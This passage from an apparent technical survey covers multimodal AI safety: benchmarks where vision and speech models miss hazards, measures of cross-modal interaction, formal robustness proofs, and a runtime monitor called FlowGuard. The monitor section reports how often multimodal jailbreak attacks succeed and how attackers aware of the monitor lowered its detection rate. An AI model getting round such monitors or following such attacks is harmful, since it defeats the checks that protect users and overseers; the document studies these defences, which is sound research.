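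A model may recognise an object without mentioning it, so asking it directly is a better way to tell these failures apart than reading its answers. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of pairs that differ as little as possible. In 57 of them, only one word of the request changes. With a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. In another 60, only a small part of the image changes, such as the colour of a traffic light.

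For each change to an image, the researchers also wrote a question about what the image shows, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The table gives the results for the 60 image pairs. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about what the images show | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Correct about safety | 28 | 15 | 23 |
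| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

InternVL3-8B gave the right safety verdicts for about 15 of the 60 pairs, which is no better than guessing. Gemma-3-12B missed the fewest hazards, but it also judged far more of the safe images to be unsafe.

The three models together judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of these cases, or 78 percent, they answered the question about the unsafe image correctly. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question has only two possible answers. If we count only the cases in which the model answered correctly for both the safe and the unsafe image, the figure is 54 of 78, or 69 percent.

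Palaskar and colleagues report a lower figure. In 34 percent of wrong verdicts about a pair, the model had rated both the picture and the text correctly when it saw them separately. But their wrong verdicts include false alarms and mistakes about borderline pairs as well as missed hazards. They also tested whether the model could judge if each part was safe, not whether it could identify what the part showed. A model can recognize that a traffic light is red without judging whether a picture of one is safe.

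Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also traced where models lose information about the hazard. They copied internal activity from a model's run on a safe input into its run on the matching unsafe input, one layer and position at a time, and checked whether the verdict changed. In early layers, the information that determines the verdict is at the changed part of the image. In middle layers it moves to the text after the image, and later to the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer. When a model identified a hazard but classified the image as safe, this information had not passed properly from the image to the text. Strengthening that connection corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards.

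The same internal stages appeared in two newer open models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. None of the studies in this section tested the leading closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear how often those models fail this way.

### The same failure with sound

The problem also occurs with speech. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight versions of speech models requests whose words are harmless but whose sound calls for a different response. In one task, a child asks how to use a power drill. To respond safely, the model has to detect that the speaker is a child and suggest getting help from an adult. Before each request, the researchers told the model that the speaker's voice and background sounds might matter.

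They then separated three possible causes of failure. To check whether a model could detect the audio cue, they asked it directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult. To check whether it could give the right response, they added a written note that the speaker was a child.

Gemini 3 Pro identified a child's voice 83.1 percent of the time but responded safely to only 39.5 percent of the requests. Its safe response rate rose to 85.0 percent with the written note. Qwen3-Omni, an open model, identified the voice 90.0 percent of the time but responded safely to only 0.5 percent of the requests.

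Other failures had different causes. Kimi-Audio had a perception problem, as it identified the child's voice only 1.3 percent of the time. When an angry speaker asked about a dangerous tool, Gemini 3 Pro responded safely only 32.0 percent of the time, even with the anger described in writing. It failed mostly because it did not try to calm the speaker down first, which was the expected response.

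Most of the speech was synthetic. When people recorded the same scripts for several tasks, average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, but these recordings did not include the child's voice.

### What the two failures mean for contracts

Failures of perception and failures of judgement violate different contracts. A perception contract could guarantee that the model reports a red traffic light as red, assuming that the light is clearly visible. A judgement contract could assume that this report is correct and guarantee that the model answers "no" to "Can I cross now?" Better perception alone could have fixed at most 17 of the 78 missed hazards, those in which the model got the question about the unsafe image wrong.

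Putting what the model perceives into words is one way to make the boundary between perception and judgement explicit. In tests by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, replacing the image with a caption made little difference when the hazard depended on one word of the request. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 42 of 57 such pairs correctly with a caption, 43 with the image and 23 with neither. But a caption is only useful if it mentions what matters for the request, and a general description of a street may leave out the colour of the traffic light.

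The speech results suggest how much an explicit boundary could help. Suppose a system first asks Gemini 3 Pro whether the speaker is a child, then adds the answer to the request in writing. Perception fails for 16.9 percent of the recordings and judgement fails for 15.0 percent. Together, these failures affect at most 31.9 percent of the recordings, so at least 68.1 percent would get a safe response, compared with 39.5 percent when the model responds to the audio directly. This is an estimate for one set of recordings, not a proof, and it leaves out adults whom the system would mistake for children.

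## How can cross-modal interaction be measured, and does measuring it help a proof?

Safety benchmarks count wrong answers, but they don't measure how much an answer depends on the combination of inputs. Developers often investigate this by highlighting the parts of each input that seem to matter, using a heatmap for an image and marked words for text. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that explaining one modality at a time is misleading. The main example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a patient's notes. The model may have ignored the X-ray and relied on a phrase in the notes, but a clinician who sees areas of the lungs highlighted and symptoms marked in the text may assume that it checked one against the other.

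Explaining the image and the text separately leaves out the mixed difference, the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. Suppose a score is 1 when the image and the text each contain some feature, and 0 otherwise. If both features are present, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the two separate explanations assign 2 points of credit for a score of 1. If both are absent, adding either one alone changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, although adding both raises the score by 1.

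### The best additive approximation

Hessel and Lee measure interaction by removing it. Their empirical multimodally-additive projection replaces a model's scores with the closest ones that a text-only model plus an image-only model could produce. It takes N pairs of texts and images and runs the model on all N² combinations, including texts with images they never accompanied. The additive score for a text t and an image v is then

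(average score of t over all images) + (average score of v over all texts) − (average over all combinations).

The first two terms each include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. The calculation for the example score above is as follows.

| | Image without feature | Image with feature | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text with feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
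| Column average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The additive scores are 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 when both features are absent, 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 when one is present, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 when both are. Subtracting these from the actual scores leaves remainders of 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. The remainders sum to zero in every row and column, so no adjustment to a text's or an image's contribution could reduce the total squared error. Hessel and Lee prove that the projection always gives the unique additive scores with the smallest squared error over all N² combinations.

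The remainder for a pair is also the average of the mixed differences between that pair and every pair in the table. For the bottom right cell, three of the four differences are zero because the pairs being compared share a text or an image. The fourth is 1, so the average is 0.25.

An approximation can give the right answers even when its scores are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the additive scores above still pick out the one correct cell. But if the answer is yes only when exactly one feature is present (exclusive-or), every row and column average is 0.5. Every additive score is then also 0.5, so the approximation contains no information about the answer.

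### How much trained models rely on interaction

Hessel and Lee applied the projection to several trained models. VQA 2.0 and GQA are sets of questions about pictures, balanced so that a model has to use both the picture and the question. The other three tasks in the table use social media posts.

| Task | Measure | Best model | Additive approximation | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | accuracy | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
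| GQA | accuracy | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Intent of an Instagram post | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| How a tweet's image relates to its text | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

On six of the seven social media tasks tested, removing the interaction made almost no difference. On tweet sentiment, the best model, which can represent interactions, scored 80.9, while a purely additive model scored 76.1. The best model's own additive approximation scored 80.7, so almost all of its advantage came from something other than interactions.

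These results describe only the models and data tested. They don't show that the tasks need no interaction, since a better model might learn interactions that these did not. Running every combination also takes a lot of computation. A test set of 500 pairs requires 250,000 runs, and for larger sets Hessel and Lee recommend repeating the calculation on random samples of about 500 pairs.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

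Partial information decomposition measures what two inputs reveal about an output, which can be a model's answer or the correct one. It builds on mutual information, I(X; Y), the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that inputs X₁ and X₂ carry about Y into parts. Redundant information R is available from either input. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one of them, and synergistic information S only from the two together. For two inputs this gives

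I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin tosses. Either toss alone leaves the output at fifty-fifty, so both sides of the first two equations are 0. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be 0. The two tosses together determine the output, so they provide 1 bit of information about it, and S = 1 bit.

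AND is harder. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. Knowing both inputs removes all of it. If X₁ is 0, the output is 0, and if X₁ is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning X₁ alone therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, which means it provides 0.311 bits of information about the output. The same is true of X₂.

That gives three equations for four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares the values of R that different definitions produce for AND. The other columns follow from the equations.

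| Definition of redundancy | R | U₁ and U₂, each | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible value | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| One intermediate definition | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Largest possible value, which several common definitions give | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both ends of the range can be defended. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that R must be 0 because the inputs are independent and have no information in common. But a 0 on either input settles the output in the same way, which suggests that the inputs do provide overlapping information about it. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) gives R = 0.311 and calls this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the output is computed, not from any resemblance between the inputs.

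Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus after more than 15 years of work. An early objection to Williams and Beer's own measure was that it assigns one bit of redundancy when the output is simply a copy of two independent bits, although each bit tells us about a different half of the output.

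Some of the disagreement can't be resolved. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no decomposition can keep all three of these basic properties of ordinary information: it is never negative, relabelling values doesn't change it, and the information about a two-part output equals the information about one part plus the information about the other given the first.

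Some conclusions, however, hold under every definition in which R is non-negative. Subtracting the equations gives S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y), which is 0.189 bits for AND. Since R is at least 0, AND has at least 0.189 bits of synergy. A lower limit like this is safer to report than a single value that depends on the definition.

### Estimating the parts for images, text and sound

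*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of synergy from *Quantifying unique information* (2013). The definition compares the real dataset with every hypothetical dataset in which each input alone has the same relationship to the output, but the inputs may be related to each other differently. Synergy is the information the inputs together provide about the output in the real dataset, minus the least they together provide in any of the hypothetical ones.

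For AND, we can find the smallest value by hand. When the output is 1, we keep both inputs at 1. When the output is 0, which happens three quarters of the time, we set both inputs to 0 in two thirds of cases and both to 1 in the remaining third. Each input then has the same relationship to the output as before, but the two inputs are always equal, so together they provide only the 0.311 bits that either provides alone. No dataset that preserves those relationships can go lower, so synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

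Images and recordings have far too many possible values for this. One of Liang and colleagues' two estimators groups the inputs into clusters and solves the resulting optimisation problem exactly, which works for up to about 100 values per variable. The other trains neural networks to construct the imaginary dataset from small batches of examples.

Both estimators gave the right values for AND and exclusive-or but were much less accurate on artificial high-dimensional data. On a dataset with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, they estimated only 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, along with some redundancy that wasn't there. They correctly estimated synergy to be the largest part, so the ranking of the parts is more reliable than their sizes.

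On real data, the estimates mostly matched expectations. Synergy made up 75 percent of the information in VQA 2.0 and 83 percent in CLEVR, both sets of questions about pictures. It was also the largest part in a dataset of sarcastic speech, where tone often contradicts the words. In hospital records, nearly all the information came from one modality. People also rated the interactions in six datasets, and in four of them their ratings matched the estimates on which part was largest.

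Missing data can distort these figures. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical study that estimated the share of diagnostic information unique to the X-ray. The estimate was 5 percent when the analysis included only patients with complete records, and fell to 1.8 percent after correcting for the missing records.

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that the two-input definition Liang and colleagues use can't be extended to a full decomposition for three or more modalities without some parts becoming negative.

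### Six ways to distribute facts

A more direct approach is to control which modality carries the information and see whether a model can use it. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models simple logic puzzles. A typical puzzle gives the fact that Bob is curious and the rule that curious people are purple, and the model must choose which of four statements about Bob is true. The rules were always text, but the facts could be text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. Each condition had 1,000 puzzles.

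The table gives average accuracy when the facts were spread over all three modalities and when the deciding facts were in text alone. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Pattern | What the modalities contain | Spread out | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the same fact in each | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| Alternative | a different sufficient fact in each | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| Entailment | steps of one chain, with the last step in text | 83.2 | 96.0 |
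| Independence | one useful fact, with distractions elsewhere | 70.3 | 94.5 |
| Complementary | three facts that are all necessary | 52.0 | 94.6 |
| Contradictory | facts that support different answers | no correct answer | – |

The complementary pattern works like AND with three inputs, and it caused the largest drop in accuracy. Accuracy was lower than when all three facts were in speech (82.4 percent) or in diagrams (73.2 percent), so the models' difficulty with particular modalities can't fully explain the drop. But the models varied a lot. With the facts spread across modalities, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 79.1 percent, almost as well as with diagrams alone, while Baichuan-Omni scored 30.2 percent.

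In the contradictory pattern, the models followed different modalities. Baichuan-Omni gave the diagram's answer 49.0 percent of the time, although diagrams were its weakest modality in the independence and complementary tests. Qwen2.5-Omni most often followed the speech, and the other two followed the text.

### Why a small average is not a bound

Mutual information, the additive projection's effect on accuracy, and puzzle scores are all averages over data, but a proof needs a limit on the largest mixed difference. An average can hide a serious weakness even on ordinary data. Wen and colleagues cite a sarcasm detector whose F1 score was about 89 when the modalities were redundant and about 24 when the sarcasm came from their combination.

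The gap between the average and the worst case can be far larger than that. Suppose there are 1,000 permitted images and 1,000 permitted texts, and a model gives a harmful answer (1) to one of the million pairs and a harmless answer (0) to the rest.

- The average size of the remainder after the additive projection is about 0.000004.
- With a threshold of 0.5, the additive approximation gives the same answer as the model for 999,999 pairs.
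- Synergy is less than 0.00003 bits under any non-negative definition, because the total uncertainty about the output is smaller than that.
- The mixed difference is 1 for a change to the harmful pair from any pair with a different image and a different text.

Separate proofs about the image and the text could both be correct for such a pair without ruling out the harmful answer. Testing 10,000 random pairs would miss it 99 percent of the time, but someone searching for it deliberately might find it.

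A small average remainder limits how common large interactions can be. If the remainders average 0.000004 in size, at most 8 text-image pairs in a million can have a remainder above 0.5. That may be good enough for a claim about randomly chosen pairs, provided the system receives the same mix of pairs in use. But the additive projection averages over texts and images paired at random, and people rarely pair them that way.

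Measurement can also disprove a proposed bound. If four runs of the model give a mixed difference of 0.4, no bound below 0.4 can hold. Proving an upper bound is harder. The additive scores cancel in the mixed difference, leaving only four remainders. If no remainder is larger than ε, the mixed difference is at most 4ε. The two-by-two table reaches this bound, with remainders of 0.25 and a mixed difference of 1. But ε has to hold for every permitted pair, including pairs that nobody has run.

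### Choosing where to split a system

When interaction contributes little to a model's performance, a designer can remove it instead of bounding it. Judging by Hessel and Lee's results, an additive replacement for the Instagram model would lose about 0.2 points. Its mixed difference would be zero, so bounds proved separately for its text and image parts could be added together. The replacement could handle new inputs by averaging the original model's scores over a fixed set of texts and images, or by using two separate networks trained to imitate those averages.

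The same replacement would lower the score on VQA 2.0 by 30 points, so a designer would have to split that system somewhere else. The amount of synergy depends on what counts as the two inputs. With exclusive-or, if one component receives both bits and outputs whether they differ, no synergy is left for later components to handle. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect when they described the same points by their horizontal and vertical positions and then by distance and angle. The total information stayed the same, but its division into parts changed completely.

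Wang and colleagues' results support separating the recognition of facts from reasoning about them. The models recognised individual facts almost perfectly in every modality, and accuracy improved substantially when the researchers had them list all the facts before reasoning from the list. The same boundary between perception and judgement seemed promising for safety questions.

Measuring a network only at its last layer can miss interaction between the picture and the question that happened earlier. Wen and colleagues describe an analysis of LLaVA that traced the parts of the information layer by layer. By the last layer, 82 percent of the information was unique to the language side and less than 2 percent was synergistic. A likely explanation is that earlier layers had already moved information from the picture to the language side, so a split at the last layer would come after most of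 the interaction.

### Monitoring a system in use

Measurements can also help detect unusual combinations while a system runs. Ordinary questions about pictures depend on interaction, so a monitor can't raise an alarm whenever two inputs interact strongly. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowGuard, a monitor that learns what normal interaction looks like and flags departures from it.

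FlowGuard runs the model on the question without the picture, on the picture with a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and on the actual pair. Each time, it records the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. It then calculates four numbers:

- how far the joint prediction is from the text-only prediction;
- how far the joint prediction is from the picture-only prediction;
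- how closely the two single-input predictions agree;
- how much more certain the joint prediction is than the other two are on average.

Yeon and colleagues took the idea from partial information decomposition, but they say that FlowGuard does not compute that decomposition. The last of its four numbers, which they call synergy, is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the two single-input predictions minus the entropy of the joint prediction. Synergy was 0.42 for harmless inputs and −0.31 in one test where an attack pushed both modalities towards the same opening words. An anomaly detector then flags unusual values of the four numbers. It is trained on 10,000 harmless pairs from VQAv2, so it needs no examples of attacks.

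The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B and harmful requests from three benchmarks, including VLSU, whose unsafe pairs were discussed in the previous section. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time without a defence, but no attack succeeded more than 14.2 percent of the time with FlowGuard. FlowGuard also cut the rate of harmful answers to VLSU's unsafe requests from 36.8 to 3.1 percent when no attack was added.

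FlowGuard's overall AUROC was 0.942, meaning it rated a random attack as more unusual than a random harmless input about 94 percent of the time. It worked less well against text-only attacks. An attack that fills the prompt with many examples still succeeded 12.9 to 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 to 9.1 percent for attacks that combined modalities. Attackers who knew how FlowGuard worked and tried to make their inputs look normal reduced the AUROC to as low as 0.78 before their attacks stopped working.

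The false alarm rate was 2.4 percent, which is low for a test but could be a problem in use. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks and produce about 24,000 false alarms. Even if FlowGuard caught every attack, 96 percent of its alarms would be false. Running a slower check after an alarm is therefore better than refusing the request outright.

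## How do proofs about single inputs combine when several inputs change?

Separate guarantees for two inputs don't prove that both can safely change by the full amount at once. This is true even when a model adds the evidence from each modality, so that its mixed difference is always zero.

### A shared budget

Suppose an additive model classifies an image with a caption. Its margin, m, is the score of the chosen answer minus the highest score among the other answers, and the answer changes when m falls below zero. Let L₁ be the model's sensitivity to the image, called a Lipschitz constant, meaning that changing the image by a distance r₁ lowers m by at most L₁r₁. L₂ and r₂ are the same quantities for the text.

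If only the image changes, the answer is safe as long as r₁ is less than m/L₁. If only the text changes, it is safe as long as r₂ is less than m/L₂. If both change, the losses add up, so the answer is safe when

L₁r₁ + L₂r₂ < m.

With m = 6, L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 3, the separate radii are 3 for the image and 2 for the text. Changing both by nearly those amounts could lower the margin by almost 12, nearly twice its original value. An image change of 1.5 could lower the margin by 3, half its value, which leaves room for a text change of less than 1. If five modalities change together and share the margin equally, each can change by just under a fifth of its separate radius.

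No better rule is possible without knowing more about the model. If the margin is 6 − 2u − 3v, where u and v are the sizes of the two changes, it is exactly zero at u = 1.5 and v = 1.

Researchers sometimes give a single radius for the joint change, measured as √(r₁² + r₂²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every joint change smaller than m/√(L₁² + L₂²) is safe. In the example this is 6/√13, or about 1.66, which is less than either separate radius. But the joint radius depends on the units. If we measure the image in units a tenth of the size, L₁ becomes 0.2 and the joint radius becomes about 2.00, although the model is the same. Separate limits for each modality avoid this problem.

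The rule has to hold for every rival answer, not only the one with the closest score. For example, a rival 6 points behind with a sensitivity of 2 can't win until the input changes by 3, but a rival 8 points behind with a sensitivity of 8 might win after a change of 1.

### Relying on a fragile modality

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, proved a version of this rule for models that join the outputs of two encoders and apply a linear classifier. For the correct label and a rival, let ζ₁ measure how far the first encoder's output is on the correct side of the boundary between them. Let τ₁ be the sensitivity of ζ₁ to the input and c₁ the weight that the classifier gives it. With the same quantities for the second encoder and a constant β, their Theorem 3.3 states that a joint change must have a size of at least

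(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

to reach the boundary. The numerator is the margin, and c₁τ₁ and c₂τ₂ are the sensitivities L₁ and L₂, so this is the joint radius above.

The formula shows why it is risky to rely on a fragile modality. Suppose the margin is 6 and the sensitivities are 30 for sound and 3 for video. The joint radius is then 0.199, and making the model completely insensitive to the video would raise the radius only to 0.2. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages this imbalance. Once a model can get most answers right from the sound, it learns little from the video. The video then adds little to the margin, while the sound gets a large weight.

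They tested this on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos with sound. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.3 to 48.0 percent without the video and to 23.0 percent without the sound, so it relied mainly on the sound. The table shows the accuracy of this model and three alternatives when an attacker changed one modality.

| Training | No attack | Attack on video | Attack on sound |
|---|---|---|---|
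| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
| On attacked examples | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 |
| Their method plus attacked examples | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 |

The method first enlarges the weaker modality's margin, then adjusts the weights to increase the proved radius. Adding it to training on attacked examples raised accuracy under attacks on both modalities from 50.7 to 60.2 percent on Kinetics-Sounds, but by only about half a point on two other datasets. These results measure resistance to particular attacks, and a stronger attack might lower accuracy further. Only the theorem's lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary is a guarantee.

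Yang and colleagues also tried their method on a transformer, a network built from attention layers. Their theorem assumes that the modalities stay separate until the end, but both inputs influence every token in a transformer, so they used only the step that enlarges margins. Accuracy under a joint attack rose from 32.6 to 34.0 percent.

### When inputs multiply

Suppose the margin is 1 − 4uv, where u is a change to the image and v is a change to the text. If only one input changes, uv is 0 and the margin stays at 1, however large the change is. Both separate radii are therefore infinite. But if u and v are both 0.5, the margin falls to 0, and any larger joint change makes the answer wrong.

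Both slopes of the margin are zero at the original input, so estimating the sensitivities from them doesn't reveal the problem. The mixed difference does, because it is −4uv, which cancels the whole margin at u = v = 0.5.

The repair is to prove a limit on the mixed difference and subtract it from the margin. If the mixed difference can't lower the margin by more than B, the answer is safe when

L₁r₁ + L₂r₂ + B < m.

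Here L₁ only has to hold for the original text and L₂ for the original image, so existing proofs about single inputs are enough for those terms. In the example, L₁ and L₂ are both zero and B is 4r₁r₂. The rule then proves that the answer is safe whenever r₁r₂ is less than 0.25, which is the true limit.

For smooth functions, B can be calculated from the mixed second derivative, which measures how quickly the sensitivity to one input changes as the other changes. If its size is at most K throughout the permitted region, the mixed difference is at most Kr₁r₂. The table adds an interaction with K = 1 to the earlier example, whose margin is 6.

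| Image change r₁ | Text change r₂ | 2r₁ + 3r₂ | 2r₁ + 3r₂ + r₁r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.70 | 5.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.50 | 6.76 |

The interaction doesn't affect the rows where only one input changes, but in the last row it raises the possible loss above 6, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The method of changing one input at a time, described earlier, also works. In the multiplicative example, changing the text first does not lower the margin. The margin's sensitivity to the image is then at most 4r₂, so changing the image lowers the margin by at most 4r₁r₂, which is again the exact worst-case reduction. Using the worst-case sensitivity for both steps would count the interaction twice and give a bound of 8r₁r₂. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.4, this bound is 1.28, so the proof would fail even though the true reduction is at most 0.64.

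As with Spera's capabilities, checking every pair is not enough when there are three inputs. If the inputs change by u, v and w, a margin of 1 − 8uvw stays at 1 when only two of them change, but falls to zero when all three change by 0.5.

### Products inside cross-attention

Multiplication is a basic part of cross-attention. In a typical design, each piece of text produces a vector called a query, and each patch of the image produces two vectors, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score for each patch. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which Bollig defines as

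weight of patch i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

where sᵢ is the score of patch i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so information from the text and image is multiplied twice.

Attention over two image patches can behave much like the multiplicative example. Suppose the patches have keys k and 0 and values 1 and 0, where k depends on the image, and the query q depends on the text. The output is then e^(qk) / (e^(qk) + 1), which is 0.5 when q = k = 0. If only the text or only the image changes, either q or k is still 0, so the output stays at 0.5. If both change so that q = k = 2, the output rises to 0.98.

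The same formula shows why attention has no fixed sensitivity to the text. At q = 0, the output changes by k/4 per unit change in q, which is 2.5 if k is 10 and 25 if k is 100. A limit on sensitivity to the text therefore requires a limit on the size of the image's keys.

Real inputs are bounded, so a network's sensitivity has a limit, but that limit can be too large to be useful. Researchers often calculate one by multiplying the sensitivities of the network's layers. If each of 12 layers can triple a change, the product is 3¹², or 531,441. The real effect may be far smaller, because an input that causes the largest change in one layer needn't do so in the next.

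### How verifiers enclose a product

Verifiers usually get tighter results by calculating a range for each quantity in the network. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. To multiply two intervals, it multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results.

Interval bounds don't capture how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the text can produce any query q between −1 and 1, and two nearly identical patches have keys k₁ and k₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. Their scores are s₁ = qk₁ and s₂ = qk₂. Interval arithmetic bounds each score between −1.1 and 1.1, so their difference could be as large as 2.2. With only these two patches, the weight of either one could then be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. But both scores use the same query, so their difference is q(k₁ − k₂), which is at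 most 0.2 in magnitude. The weights therefore stay between 0.45 and 0.55.

Linear envelopes keep track of the shared query. They enclose a product between flat surfaces, using the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. For instance, q + 1 and 1.1 − k₁ are both at least 0, and multiplying them out gives an upper limit on s₁. Doing the same with 1 − q and 1.1 − k₂ gives a lower limit on s₂:

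s₁ ≤ 1.1q − k₁ + 1.1

s₂ ≥ 1.1q + k₂ − 1.1.

Subtracting cancels q and leaves s₁ − s₂ ≤ 2.2 − k₁ − k₂. The lower ends of the key ranges similarly give s₁ − s₂ ≤ k₁ + k₂ − 1.8. Adding these two inequalities and halving the result gives s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0.2, the exact limit.

Even the best linear envelope can differ from the product of two variables by up to a quarter of the width of one variable's range times the width of the other's. Halving both ranges creates four smaller problems, each with a quarter of the maximum error. Branch and bound repeats such splits until the verifier proves the property on every piece, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

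Splitting every input is impossible for an image with thousands of pixels, so verifiers usually split a few quantities inside the network instead. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best-performing tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can handle transformers and split on many kinds of nonlinear operation.

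### Proof through the encoders' outputs

A verifier can also divide a multimodal model at the outputs of its encoders. It proves that every permitted image produces a vector in some set Z₁ and every permitted text produces a vector in some set Z₂. It then proves that the fusion step gives a safe answer for every pair of vectors with one from Z₁ and one from Z₂. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, with the two sets as the contracts.

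The proof is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe model, because every joint change leads to one of the pairs it covers. But it may also cover pairs that never occur. Suppose a camera and a lidar both measure the distance to an obstacle, and their encoders always return the same number, z₁ = z₂, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The difference z₁ − z₂ is then always 0, but a proof over all pairs has to allow z₁ = 1 with z₂ = −1, so it can only show that the difference is between −2 and 2. If a car brakes whenever the two numbers differ by more than 0.5, this proof can't rule out needless braking.

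The loss comes from the shared obstacle. If an attacker can instead change the image and the text independently, every permitted image can occur with every permitted text, so all pairs of actual encoder outputs are possible and considering them all loses nothing. Z₁ and Z₂ can still be too large, for example if each is a box drawn around a curved set of outputs.

Assuming that z₁ always equals z₂ gives the exact answer for the car, but it makes the proof unsound if the sensors can disagree. With a dirty lens, the camera might report 1 while the lidar reports −1, and the proof doesn't cover that case. An attacker who can alter only one sensor can also break the assumption.

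It is better to assume a limit on how far apart the measurements can be. Zonotopes can express this limit because they represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1. If z₁ = ε and z₂ = ε + 0.1δ, the shared symbol ε represents the obstacle's distance and δ represents independent error in the lidar. Subtracting cancels ε, so the measurements differ by at most 0.1. The engineer still has to justify the 0.1, and a fault that causes a larger error would require a larger term. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, uses zonotopes to track relationships between several inputs and networks.

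The safeNLP benchmark covers the case where the encoder has no proof. It uses small classifiers that recognise, for example, when someone is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, its creators generated rewordings, used a language model to convert them to vectors of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those vectors. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662.

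A proof covers all the generated rewordings, but another rewording might fall outside the box. Proving what the language model does to every permitted sentence would remove this problem. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real sentence. Using a tighter set than a box would make this less likely.

### A language for questions about several inputs

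Until recently, the standard language for giving problems to neural network verifiers could describe only one network with one input and one output. People worked around this by merging everything into a single network before verifying it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verified network was then different from the ones people deployed.

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several inputs, outputs and networks. One example declares a network that receives an image and 10 metadata values. The image has three colour channels of 224 by 224 pixels, 150,528 numbers in total. The network returns the four coordinates of a box around an object and a score for each of 1,000 possible labels.

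To check joint robustness, an engineer would limit how far each pixel and each metadata value can move, then add the condition that some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The verifier searches for an image and metadata that satisfy all these conditions together. If it proves that none exist, no permitted combination of changes alters the label.

The conditions can also mention values inside the network, so an engineer can check whether an encoder's output always stays in the set Z₁ while leaving the encoder in the model. To check the fusion step for every pair of vectors from Z₁ and Z₂, the engineer would still supply it as a separate network with two inputs, because in the full model the encoders determine which vectors reach it.

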